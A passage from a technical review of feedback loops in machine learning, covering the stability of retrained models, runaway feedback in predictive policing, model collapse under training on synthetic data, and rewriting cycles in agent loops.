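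Exceeding the limit does not always cause divergence. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on the credit records of 18,357 people. In their simulation, everyone responded to each deployment by shifting three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining diverged for large values of $\varepsilon$ but converged within a few rounds for small ones, even though 0.01 was the only value tested that met the theorem's condition.

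Adding a penalty that increases $\gamma$, such as a penalty on large parameters, can make any system meet the condition. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this can remove the equilibria worth finding. A heavy enough penalty makes any loop converge because the model stops responding to the data.

### A stable model can be a poor one

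A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data on which its own loss is even lower. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce.

Their example is a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts that the outcome is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, these are 0.267 and 0.4. When $X = 1$, the stable model predicts 76.7%, which matches the true probability, and has an average squared error of 0.179. The optimal model predicts 90% when the true probability is 80%, but its average squared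 error is lower, at 0.170, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more one-sided and so easier to predict.

So a model can have a low loss without serving the people it predicts. If the outcome in this example were default, the "optimal" lender would gain accuracy by pushing risky borrowers further towards default. In the bank example with a single number, by contrast, the two kinds of model are the same if the spread of outcomes is fixed, because the stable prediction is then exactly the average.

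The gap between stable and optimal parameters is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when predictions affect the data only weakly. When the effect is strong, the bound is too large to guarantee this, and Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with cases where the stable model has the highest loss of any model.

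Stability is also far easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produced. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. If a team retrains its support pipeline and gets nearly the same model back, it has confirmed that the model is stable but not that it is optimal.

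### Mixtures of models when the data respond strongly

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, repeated retraining may diverge, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that no other method is likely to find a stable model efficiently in general. Just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, or as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. The more precise the solution must be, the closer to 1 the hardness begins. The problem stays this hard even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another through the data, so the bank's problem, which has a single number, is easy to solve.

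Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by giving up on a single model. Their learner keeps every model it has trained and picks one at random for each case. The result rests on regret, the extra loss that a sequence of models suffered compared with the best fixed model in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta)$$

A no-regret algorithm is one for which $\text{Regret}_T/T$ falls to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever cases it receives. By the theorem, an even mixture of the $T$ models is stable, in expectation, to within $\text{Regret}_T/T$, meaning that no fixed model would beat the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. The loss must be bounded, but the data may depend on the models in any way, even discontinuously. The bound holds because the algorithm fixes each model before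 drawing a case from the data that model causes. Each case is therefore a fair sample, and the sampling errors average out to zero, leaving only the regret.

Ordinary retraining qualifies if it uses all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. In the cutoff example, the sequence then changes from an endless 1, 0, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half. For strongly convex losses, the distance from stability shrinks roughly as $\log T/T$. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ with gradient descent.

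The same argument covers several learners that affect one another's data. An earlier result required the square root of the sum of the squared ratios $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ to be below 1. Ten learners with a ratio of 0.4 each would give 1.26 and fail that test, though each alone would be well within the limit. The new theorem doesn't need this condition, which matters for pipelines whose agents share a market or a customer base. The theorem also extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. The original framework excludes such data because it assumes that redeploying an old model brings back the old data. That assumption can fail, for example because customers who have left may not return.

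Farina and Perdomo's claim that their result explains why common learning procedures do not produce runaway feedback is true only in a narrow sense. Their comparison holds the data fixed, so it can't show that a different model would have led to better data. The guarantees for specific algorithms also require the parameters to stay within a bounded range, and a model stuck at the edge of that range can count as stable. For example, if the prediction in the unstable loop with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ is capped at 100, retraining drives it up to 100, where the average outcome is 124. The best permitted prediction is still 100, so the model meets the definition of stability even though only the cap stopped the runaway.

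### What remains unproved for neural networks

All the convergence results so far assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which it isn't for a neural network. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) compares models by their predictions instead of their parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it isn't convex in the parameters. Retraining again converges if the data respond to the predictions and the response is weak enough.

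But they need a stricter assumption about the data. Their measure of the shift, the $\chi^2$ divergence, is finite only if both distributions contain the same kinds of case, so a new model may change how common each kind is but must not introduce new ones. A text-writing agent could easily violate this, for instance when customers start to quote its phrases back to it. Retraining also converges to a single set of predictions only if averaging any two available models always gives another available model. That fails for a network of fixed size, for which they prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the stable model. They also assume that each retraining finds the best possible network for its data, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

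Farina and Perdomo's theorem would apply to a network if someone supplied a no-regret algorithm for it, but the algorithms they use need convex losses or a closely related property. A weaker goal is a network that no small change to its weights would improve on its own data, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even this is PPAD-complete in general. These results leave open whether a large network settles when its makers retrain it by the usual methods on data that its outputs have changed. For a language model, $\varepsilon$ would also be hard to measure, since it is the shift in future text and user behaviour per unit change in billions of weights.

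### When a pipeline sees only where it looks

The bank's decision changes what happens to the borrower, but other decisions change only which events get recorded. The lender from the first section, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem in software that sends police to the places where past records show the most crime. Officers then find crime only where the software sent them, and their findings become the records it uses next.

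The model is a Pólya urn. The urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ in district A and $\lambda_B$ in district B, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each district to get patrols in proportion to its crime.

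If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the split stays near its starting value, so a bias in the old records persists.

Unequal rates lead to a different result. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 40% of the time in A and 60% of the time in B, so that B should get 60% of the patrols. There are 100 patrols a week, divided in proportion to all records so far, and each district starts with 100 records. On average, the counts develop like this:

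| Week | Records in A | Records in B | B's share of the next patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 120 | 130 | 52.0% |
| 2 | 139 | 161 | 53.7% |
| 3 | 158 | 193 | 55.1% |
| 8 | 243 | 365 | 60.0% |
| about 140 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 80% |
| about 1,400 | 8,100 | 73,000 | 90% |

In week 8 the split of patrols matches the true crime rates, but it does not last. The 60 patrols in B find 36 crimes and the 40 in A find 16, so 69% of the new records come from B. B's higher crime rate counts twice because it raises both the number of crimes each patrol finds and the number of patrols sent there. New records arrive in the same proportion as the old ones only when every patrol goes to B or none does. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn reaches the split with every patrol in B with probability 1 whenever B's rate is higher, even at 11% against 10%.

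The table suggests that "eventually" can be a long time. In this model, B's records grow as a power of A's, with exponent $\lambda_B/\lambda_A$. If $\lambda_B$ is 11% and $\lambda_A$ is 10%, the exponent is 1.1, and from an equal start B would get 90% of the patrols only after A's records had grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. For districts that similar, the practical danger is that the effects of an early accident or an old bias persist.

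The end state is also performatively stable, or very nearly. If all patrols go to B, all new records come from B, and the software perfectly forecasts where records will appear. The forecast would also be accurate on held-out records, since they come from the same patrols. Only an outside reference, such as a survey of victims, could reveal the error. A support pipeline has the same problem if it sends its human reviewers to whichever queue has the most recorded mistakes.

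### The Oakland simulation and the correction

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with data from Oakland, California. They started with real counts of recorded incidents, which were 609 in the district with the most, 379 in the next and 7 in one picked at random. They then simulated new crimes from estimates of drug use, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that discards old data. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, all patrols ended up going to the first district, when its correct share was 56.7% in the comparison with the second district and 61.0% in the comparison with the random one. The comparison with the second district is more informative, because the first district starts with 99% of the records in the comparison with the random one. Discarding old data probably sped up the shift, since each new record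 counts for more in a smaller urn, but the researchers found similar results without it.

They also ran the prediction model of PredPol, a commercial product, in 300 simulations of one year each. Its allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares, though they did not all go to one district. Both tests show how the methods behave under assumed conditions and are not evidence of what the police in Oakland did.

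The correction is to accept a new record with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. If A gets a share $x$, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

$$\text{A: } x \cdot \lambda_A \cdot (1-x) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-x) \cdot \lambda_B \cdot x$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ appears in both and cancels, so accepted records arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ however the patrols are split. In week 8 of the example, the pipeline would keep 40% of B's 36 records (14.4) and 60% of A's 16 (9.6), so 60% of the accepted records would come from B. With 90% of patrols in B, it would keep 5.4 of B's 54 records and 3.6 of A's 4, and B's share would again be 60%. But the filter would then discard 49 of 58 records, so learning slows down when the allocation is most lopsided. If one district gets no patrols, no records arrive from it to correct the mistake. Inverse-propensity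 weighting has the same aim but discards nothing, because it instead weights each record in inverse proportion to the attention its district received.

The filter acts only on the inputs, so a user can apply it to software whose workings are secret. With the filter, the urn appeared to converge to the correct shares, and PredPol's allocations fluctuated around them with a lot of noise.

Crimes that residents report enter the records whether or not an officer was there. These reports keep the less-patrolled district in the data, so the urn settles somewhere between the correct split of patrols and sending them all to one district. In the example with rates of 40% and 60%, if reports and discoveries have equal weight and residents' reports match the true rates, B ends up with 64.6% of the patrols instead of 60%. If reports get only a tenth of the weight, B gets 84%. Some error remains as long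 as discoveries count and the rates differ, because the discovered part of the data still counts B's higher rate twice. Filtering only the discoveries corrects the error, while filtering the reports as well would over-correct.

Both the correction and these figures assume that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rate. The correction removes the bias that comes from where officers went, but not bias in what they notice there. If officers find drugs more easily in a district where people use them on the street, the corrected urn converges to the rate at which officers find drugs. If residents of one district distrust the police and stop calling, the reports are biased as well. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail in such cases.

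## Theory and training experiments on models fed their own output

The bank's model in the previous section influenced the data its successor learned from. The loop is more direct when a language model trains on text from an earlier version, because the outputs themselves are the training data. Small errors in reproducing that data can accumulate over generations and lead to model collapse.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

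Take 100 samples from a normal distribution and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Then discard the samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve and fit again. The maximum-likelihood variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average too small:

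$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1} \mid \sigma^2_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original. Most runs end lower than this, and half end below about 13%, because the errors multiply and a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up. The centre of the curve also moves, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

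Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias in the variance estimate but does not prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this corrected estimate and proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 for any fixed sample size. The expected variance stays constant, but each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeating this shrinks the typical result. For example, a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 50% leaves 75%. With 100 samples per generation, half the runs are below about 36% of the original variance after 100 generations.

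Rare cases can disappear much sooner. If one support case in 100 involves a particular refund rule, a random sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A model fitted exactly to such a sample gives the rule a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. If each generation is fitted to a sample of 100 cases from the one before, the chance that the rule is lost by the tenth generation is about 84%.

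Both examples involve only what Shumailov and colleagues call statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples and vanishes as the sample size grows. They name two other errors. Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure and would remain even with unlimited data. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) add another source of error, the method of generating text. The usual methods favour probable sequences, so even a perfect model would over-represent common patterns in its text.

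### The language-model experiment behind the claim

Shumailov and colleagues tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), and for each block the model wrote the next 64. They then fine-tuned the next generation of the model on this generated text, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

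The researchers measured the models' perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real data had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original data, the researchers report that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, a rise of 4 to 17 points. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than the model had before fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

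The later models produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, along with some that it would never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A penalty on repetition made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

The model generated text by five-way beam search, which probably contributed to the loss of variety. This method keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and ends with one of the most probable overall. It favours common text, which adds to the effect of sampling error, so the experiment cannot show how fast a model would degrade when trained on ordinary random samples of its output.

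### Why accumulation keeps the error bounded

Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment replaces each dataset with the next one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the old data stay and each generation's output joins them. They work out the answer for linear regression, in which a model predicts a label from $d$ inputs. Each generation has $T$ examples, labelled by the previous model with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of generation $n$ on real data, beyond the noise in the labels themselves, is

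$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error in full and adds a new one of the same size. The loop gain, as defined in the first section, is 1, so old errors don't shrink. Under accumulation, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise therefore changes the weights by $1/i$ as much and contributes $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The sum of $1/i^2$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

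Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could by itself explain the improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a third rule, under which the dataset grows just as fast but is entirely synthetic. The error then grows like $\log n$. The table gives the errors as multiples of the first model's error. Its last column gives the result of the same algebra for a dataset in which every batch is real.

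| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate | Every batch real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulation prevents runaway degradation, but the hundredth model is 63% worse than the first despite having 100 times the data. The same amount of real data would have made it 100 times better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly criticizes accumulation for adding so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on the real data.

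Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. For every model size and sampling method, the error rose with each generation when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. A growing but fully synthetic dataset again slowed the rise in error without stopping it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset but provides little evidence about human writing.

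Accumulation worked less well in their image experiment. They trained a model on 200,000 photographs of faces, and its error kept rising even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Accumulation slowed this model's loss of variety, but the experiment does not show that the loss would have stopped.

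### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute over accumulation is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare cases. In one image experiment from 2023, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who defined collapse as error that grows without limit, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

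Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete all their data after each generation, whereas training sets have actually grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. The bell-curve theorem of Shumailov and colleagues proves that the expected squared distance between the fitted and original curves grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean causes this growth, not the vanishing tails. In nearly every run, the variance shrinks toward zero, so the mean also stops moving. The expected distance diverges because of rare runs in which the variance becomes very large.

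Their argument is weaker on loss of variety. They concede that the threat to rare cases is real, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can lose variety while its variance hardly changes. The paper describes an image generator that was trained on 32,768 real pictures and then repeatedly retrained on its own. Early generations produced new images, but after several rounds the model could only reproduce its training images. Its pictures had gathered into tight clusters, but the clusters were spread about as widely as the original data, so a team that monitored only the variance would have missed the loss.

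*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that even a small share of synthetic data can induce collapse, and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. But it is irreversible only if the developer has discarded the original data, since otherwise the developer can train again from them.

The claim about small shares comes from Dohmatob and colleagues. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) explain that their setting differs because it has no repeated loop. A single model trains on a dataset in which some labels come from a bad model whose rule differs from the true one. More data cannot average that difference away. If 1% of the labels are too high by 10 points, the model's average prediction ends up 0.1 points too high, however many examples it has. A small synthetic share can therefore keep the error above some minimum,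 which matters to a developer paying for more data to reduce it. This does not imply that the error will grow from one generation to the next.

### Tests of accumulation and of fresh real data

Barzilai and Shamir's own theorem supports accumulation in a more general setting than regression. Each generation draws $n$ samples from the latest model, adds them to everything so far and fits the next model by maximum likelihood. If the distributions are smooth enough and the data determine the parameters well, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the parameters $\theta^{(T)}$ of model $T$ satisfy

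$$\left\|\theta^{(T)} - \theta^{*}\right\| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the truth, $d$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is a constant. The number of generations does not appear on the right-hand side, although $n$ has to grow slowly with it, as a power of its logarithm. The bound therefore holds even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

Barzilai and Shamir also prove that accumulating data is not enough without such assumptions. For any sample size, they construct a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second is bad with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows, even though the training set still contains all the real data. These examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir expect neural networks to meet the assumptions at least approximately. But the positive theorem also requires each generation's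 data to be plain random samples from the latest model, a condition that beam search and most filters would violate.

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves for bell curves and regression that collapse occurs unless developers retain the data or increase the amount fast enough. In the bell-curve example, adding 100 samples to each new batch does not stop the expected variance from tending to zero, but it would take about $10^{30}$ generations to halve, so the collapse is of no practical concern.

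Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a loop that resembles accumulation but replaces older real text with model output. They retrained small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. Each stage added a new portion of real text, and the latest model rewrote all the earlier portions. Only the newest portion stayed intact, so the real share fell from 100% to about a sixth. The models degraded, though not reliably until the sixth stage. A company that has its model "clean up" its old records before each retraining runs this loop, even if the archive grows every month.

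Adding a fixed share of fresh real data has a different effect from accumulation. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) examines this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A share $\alpha$ of each generation's training data is new and real, and the rest comes from the current model. As long as each generation's new error is small, an error from $m$ generations ago counts $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$ as much as a new one. If every generation adds the same error, the total levels off at about 5.3 times that error for $\alpha = 0.1$, 1.33 times for 0.5 and 1.01 times for 0.9, up to constants that depend on the model. In simulations of 20 generations, the samples scattered more and more at 10% fresh data, degraded moderately at 50% and stayed stable at 90%.

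*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) considers a generator that learns perfectly but, as is standard, stops removing noise slightly too early. With any fixed $\alpha$ below 1, fresh data make the loop converge to a single distribution, but it differs from the real one. Fine detail suffers most, and two nearby peaks can merge into one. This is another form of the stable but poor model described in the previous section, and retraining it once more would not reveal the problem. The error stops compounding if developers stop a little later in each generation, so a better generation procedure can remove this compounding even though more data cannot.

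These results do not establish a universal minimum share of real data. If a developer keeps the old data and adds synthetic data to it, the share of real data can shrink towards zero, provided the models are well behaved. If the developer discards the old data, the necessary share depends on how much error each generation adds and how much total error is acceptable in the application.

### When models supply only the labels, or feed other models

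Often the inputs are real and the model supplies only the labels, as when a support pipeline labels customers' messages by topic. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study how this affects the choice of which variables to keep before training. They used a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity, and let each generation's model label the data for the next. Three standard selection methods increasingly chose different variables than they did with real labels. Later training cannot use variables the pipeline has dropped, and a final model trained on real labels but restricted to the variables chosen with model-generated labels also got worse.

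Neither remedy is certain to work here. A fixed share of real labels keeps some of the original signal, but the sample never grows, so weak variables remain hard to tell from noise. Accumulation enlarges the sample, but it helps only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled labels. If the synthetic labels have reversed the ranking, adding more data of the same kind will reinforce the error.

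Several models can also train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in a wide range of settings, whether a model collapses depends on whether it learns, directly or through other models, from a model without stable data sources. A model that trains only on synthetic data can be safe if the model supplying that data learns from stable sources. For example, a small routing model could learn entirely from a support model's labels if the support model keeps learning from verified cases. If the support model also learned from the router's choices, an unstable router could harm both.

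### What a verifier adds, and when it speeds up the loss

Many pipelines check outputs before training on them. Barzilai and Shamir cite several papers showing that even minimal feedback from the truth can greatly reduce the risk of collapse. A verifier is an evaluator that accepts or rejects each output. Suppose it accepts output $x$ with probability $v(x)$, and the next model reproduces the accepted outputs exactly. Then

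$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,v(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,v(x)^t.$$

Because of the exponent, small differences in acceptance rates compound. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, 28% contain errors that the verifier usually catches, and 2% contain errors that it cannot distinguish from right answers. The verifier accepts 20% of the detectable errors and 95% of everything else. Accuracy rises from 70% to 90% after one round and 96% after two, then stalls at 97%, when nearly all the remaining errors are undetectable. If the verifier accepted 99% of the undetectable errors but still 95% of the right answers, the ratio of those errors to right answers would double about every 17 rounds. The later section on scores covers loops in which a model learns to exploit such preferences.

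A verifier can judge every answer correctly and still reduce variety. If two refund procedures are equally good but a grader accepts 90% of one and 80% of the other, an even split becomes 76 to 24 after ten rounds and 91 to 9 after twenty. In the bell curve example, a filter that rejects samples more than two standard deviations from the mean as outliers removes fewer than 5% of them, but each generation keeps only 77% of the previous one's variance. After ten generations, 8% of the original variance is left, whereas sampling error alone would have left 90%. Larger samples would reduce the sampling error but not the effect of the filter. Zhang and Chen cite a 2026 result by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection can accelerate collapse, and these calculations show one way that can happen.

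A filter can also favour unusual examples. Shi and colleagues selected training images that were far from their nearest neighbours, which slowed the decline in variety. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues made the model ignore, during training, every token to which it already gave a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. They report that models could then train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. In their bell-curve simulation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. Such a correction raises the gain of a shrinking loop, and pushes it above 1 if it is too strong.

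### Training on an agent's recorded runs

None of these experiments trained an agent on its own recorded runs, so applying their results to agentic pipelines takes some inference. In a recorded run, some text comes from outside the model, such as a customer's request or a booking system's replies, while the model writes the plans, tool calls and answers. Training usually teaches the model to imitate the text it wrote, so the share of real data in what it imitates may be close to zero even when half the words in the log are real. A pipeline that keeps only its last three months of runs is then close to the replacement case, unless it also keeps examples in which people did the work.

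Agents have an advantage over the models in the Shumailov experiment, because new tasks keep arriving from outside and many have outcomes that can be checked. For example, a payment record can show whether the right refund went through. These checks can partly replace fresh real data, but only for solutions the agent still attempts, because a verifier can only accept what it is given.

Keeping only successful runs also skews the training set towards easy cases. If a fifth of the cases are hard, and the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, hard cases make up only 8% of the successful runs. Customers supply the next tasks, so the share of hard tasks doesn't shrink with each round, as it would if the model also wrote them. The skew can still grow if less practice on hard cases makes the agent succeed on fewer of them. Sampling the successful runs so that a fifth of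 the training set is hard cases would correct this, but the pipeline would have to reuse a small number of hard runs or pay people to produce more.

The easiest precaution is probably to keep the original human examples unedited and include them in every retraining. This requires the pipeline to record which text came from a person and which from a model, because the two can be hard to tell apart later.

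## Experiments on text fed back to an agent or passed between agents

Each generation of model collapse requires a round of training, but a loop through an agent's context can repeat every few seconds. Such a loop can change an agent's behavior even if its weights and long-term memory stay fixed. The simplest experiments feed a model's last output back to it with the same instruction each time and record how the text changes.

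### Repeated rewriting and repeated negation

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two such loops for 50 steps each. Both used DeepSeek-R1 8B, a model small enough for a personal computer, and started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In one loop, Tacheny prompted the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. In the other, he prompted it to summarise the text and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

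To compare the sentences, Tacheny converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which tends to be high even for unrelated sentences, so Tacheny rescaled it to match human ratings. A stretch of consecutive sentences counts as a cluster if each is at least 0.8 similar to the one before and all lie within a chosen radius of the cluster's centre. The rule tolerates up to two exceptions in a row. Tacheny then defines three kinds of behaviour:

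- Contractive: from some step on, the text stays within a single cluster.
- Oscillatory: the text alternates among a finite set of clusters.
- Exploratory: the text keeps moving and finds no stable cluster.

| | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first sentence | about 0.75 after the early steps | mostly below 0.2 |
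| Clusters at a radius of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 5, 2 and 1 | none |

Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory, and concludes that the prompt controls the behaviour. The two loops clearly differ, but there is weaker evidence that the rewriting loop settles. At a radius of 0.2, the second cluster is slightly tighter than the first. At 0.1, the last two of the five clusters are looser than the first three. "Contractive" is also a weaker term here than in control theory, where runs from different starting points must approach each other. Tacheny used only one starting sentence, so the experiment could not test this.

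An embedding can also miss changes that matter. The rewriting prompt required the meaning to stay the same, yet by step 50 the sentence described music as a unifying force "for centuries", attributed a "profound, shared emotional experience" to it, and had "time zones" in place of "generations". Similarity to the original stayed near 0.75 as these changes appeared. In a support pipeline, a summary that changed a refund deadline from 14 days to 30 would probably move the embedding even less. Tacheny also scales every embedding to length 1, which puts all texts on a sphere, so no run can move away without limit. This measure would not detect runaway growth in the number of actions or in cost.

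### Two-step cycles in wording and in meaning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found oscillation where Tacheny reports none. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each starting from the last paraphrase. They compared the wording by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To measure two-step cycles, they averaged the edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier over the run, then subtracted that average from 1. This score, $\tau$, was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, whose cycle was relatively weak, and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A high $\tau$ does not prove a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would score 1. Neighbouring paraphrases differed more than paraphrases two rounds apart, which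 is better evidence of a cycle. In one example, GPT-4o-mini turned "safeguard" into "protection" and then back into "safeguard".

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to paraphrasing being reversible. The model drifts towards wordings to which it assigns high probability, and once it has reached two of them, each is a good paraphrase of the other. Other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text or translating it back and forth, also produced cycles. Neither switching between models or prompts nor replacing 5% of the text with synonyms ended the cycles. When the model was given the previous version as well as the current one, and its output had to differ from both, the model cycled through three versions instead of two.

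The sentences listed in Tacheny's appendices alternate in both loops. In the rewriting loop, from step 3 to step 13, the phrase "bridge cultural divides" appears at every odd step and "transcend cultural boundaries" at every even one. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings are close and the measure shows only small movements. In the negation loop, from step 20 to the end, every even-numbered sentence describes reality or truth as subjective, fluid or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed, objective or orderly. Tacheny's appendix describes this as oscillation between opposing positions, but the formal rule can't detect it. The rule requires clusters for oscillation, and clusters form only when consecutive sentences are similar, while these are opposites.

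Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the measures, though the experiments also differ in how they choose the next text. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates per round and fed back the most probable one, and the cycles weakened when they picked a candidate at random. Tacheny took a single random sample, which may be why the cycle in the rewriting loop broke up after step 13. Wang and colleagues stopped at round 15, so it is unclear whether their cycles would have lasted. The difference in prompts probably matters less, since Wang and colleagues' polishing task resembles Tacheny's rewriting and had a $\tau$ of 0.86.

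An agent that revises its own work until nothing changes may never stop if it falls into a two-step cycle. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model that repeatedly rewrote code alternated between a few variants, depending on the prompt. A harness that also compares each version with the one two steps earlier would catch the simplest of these cycles.

### How much a single run can show

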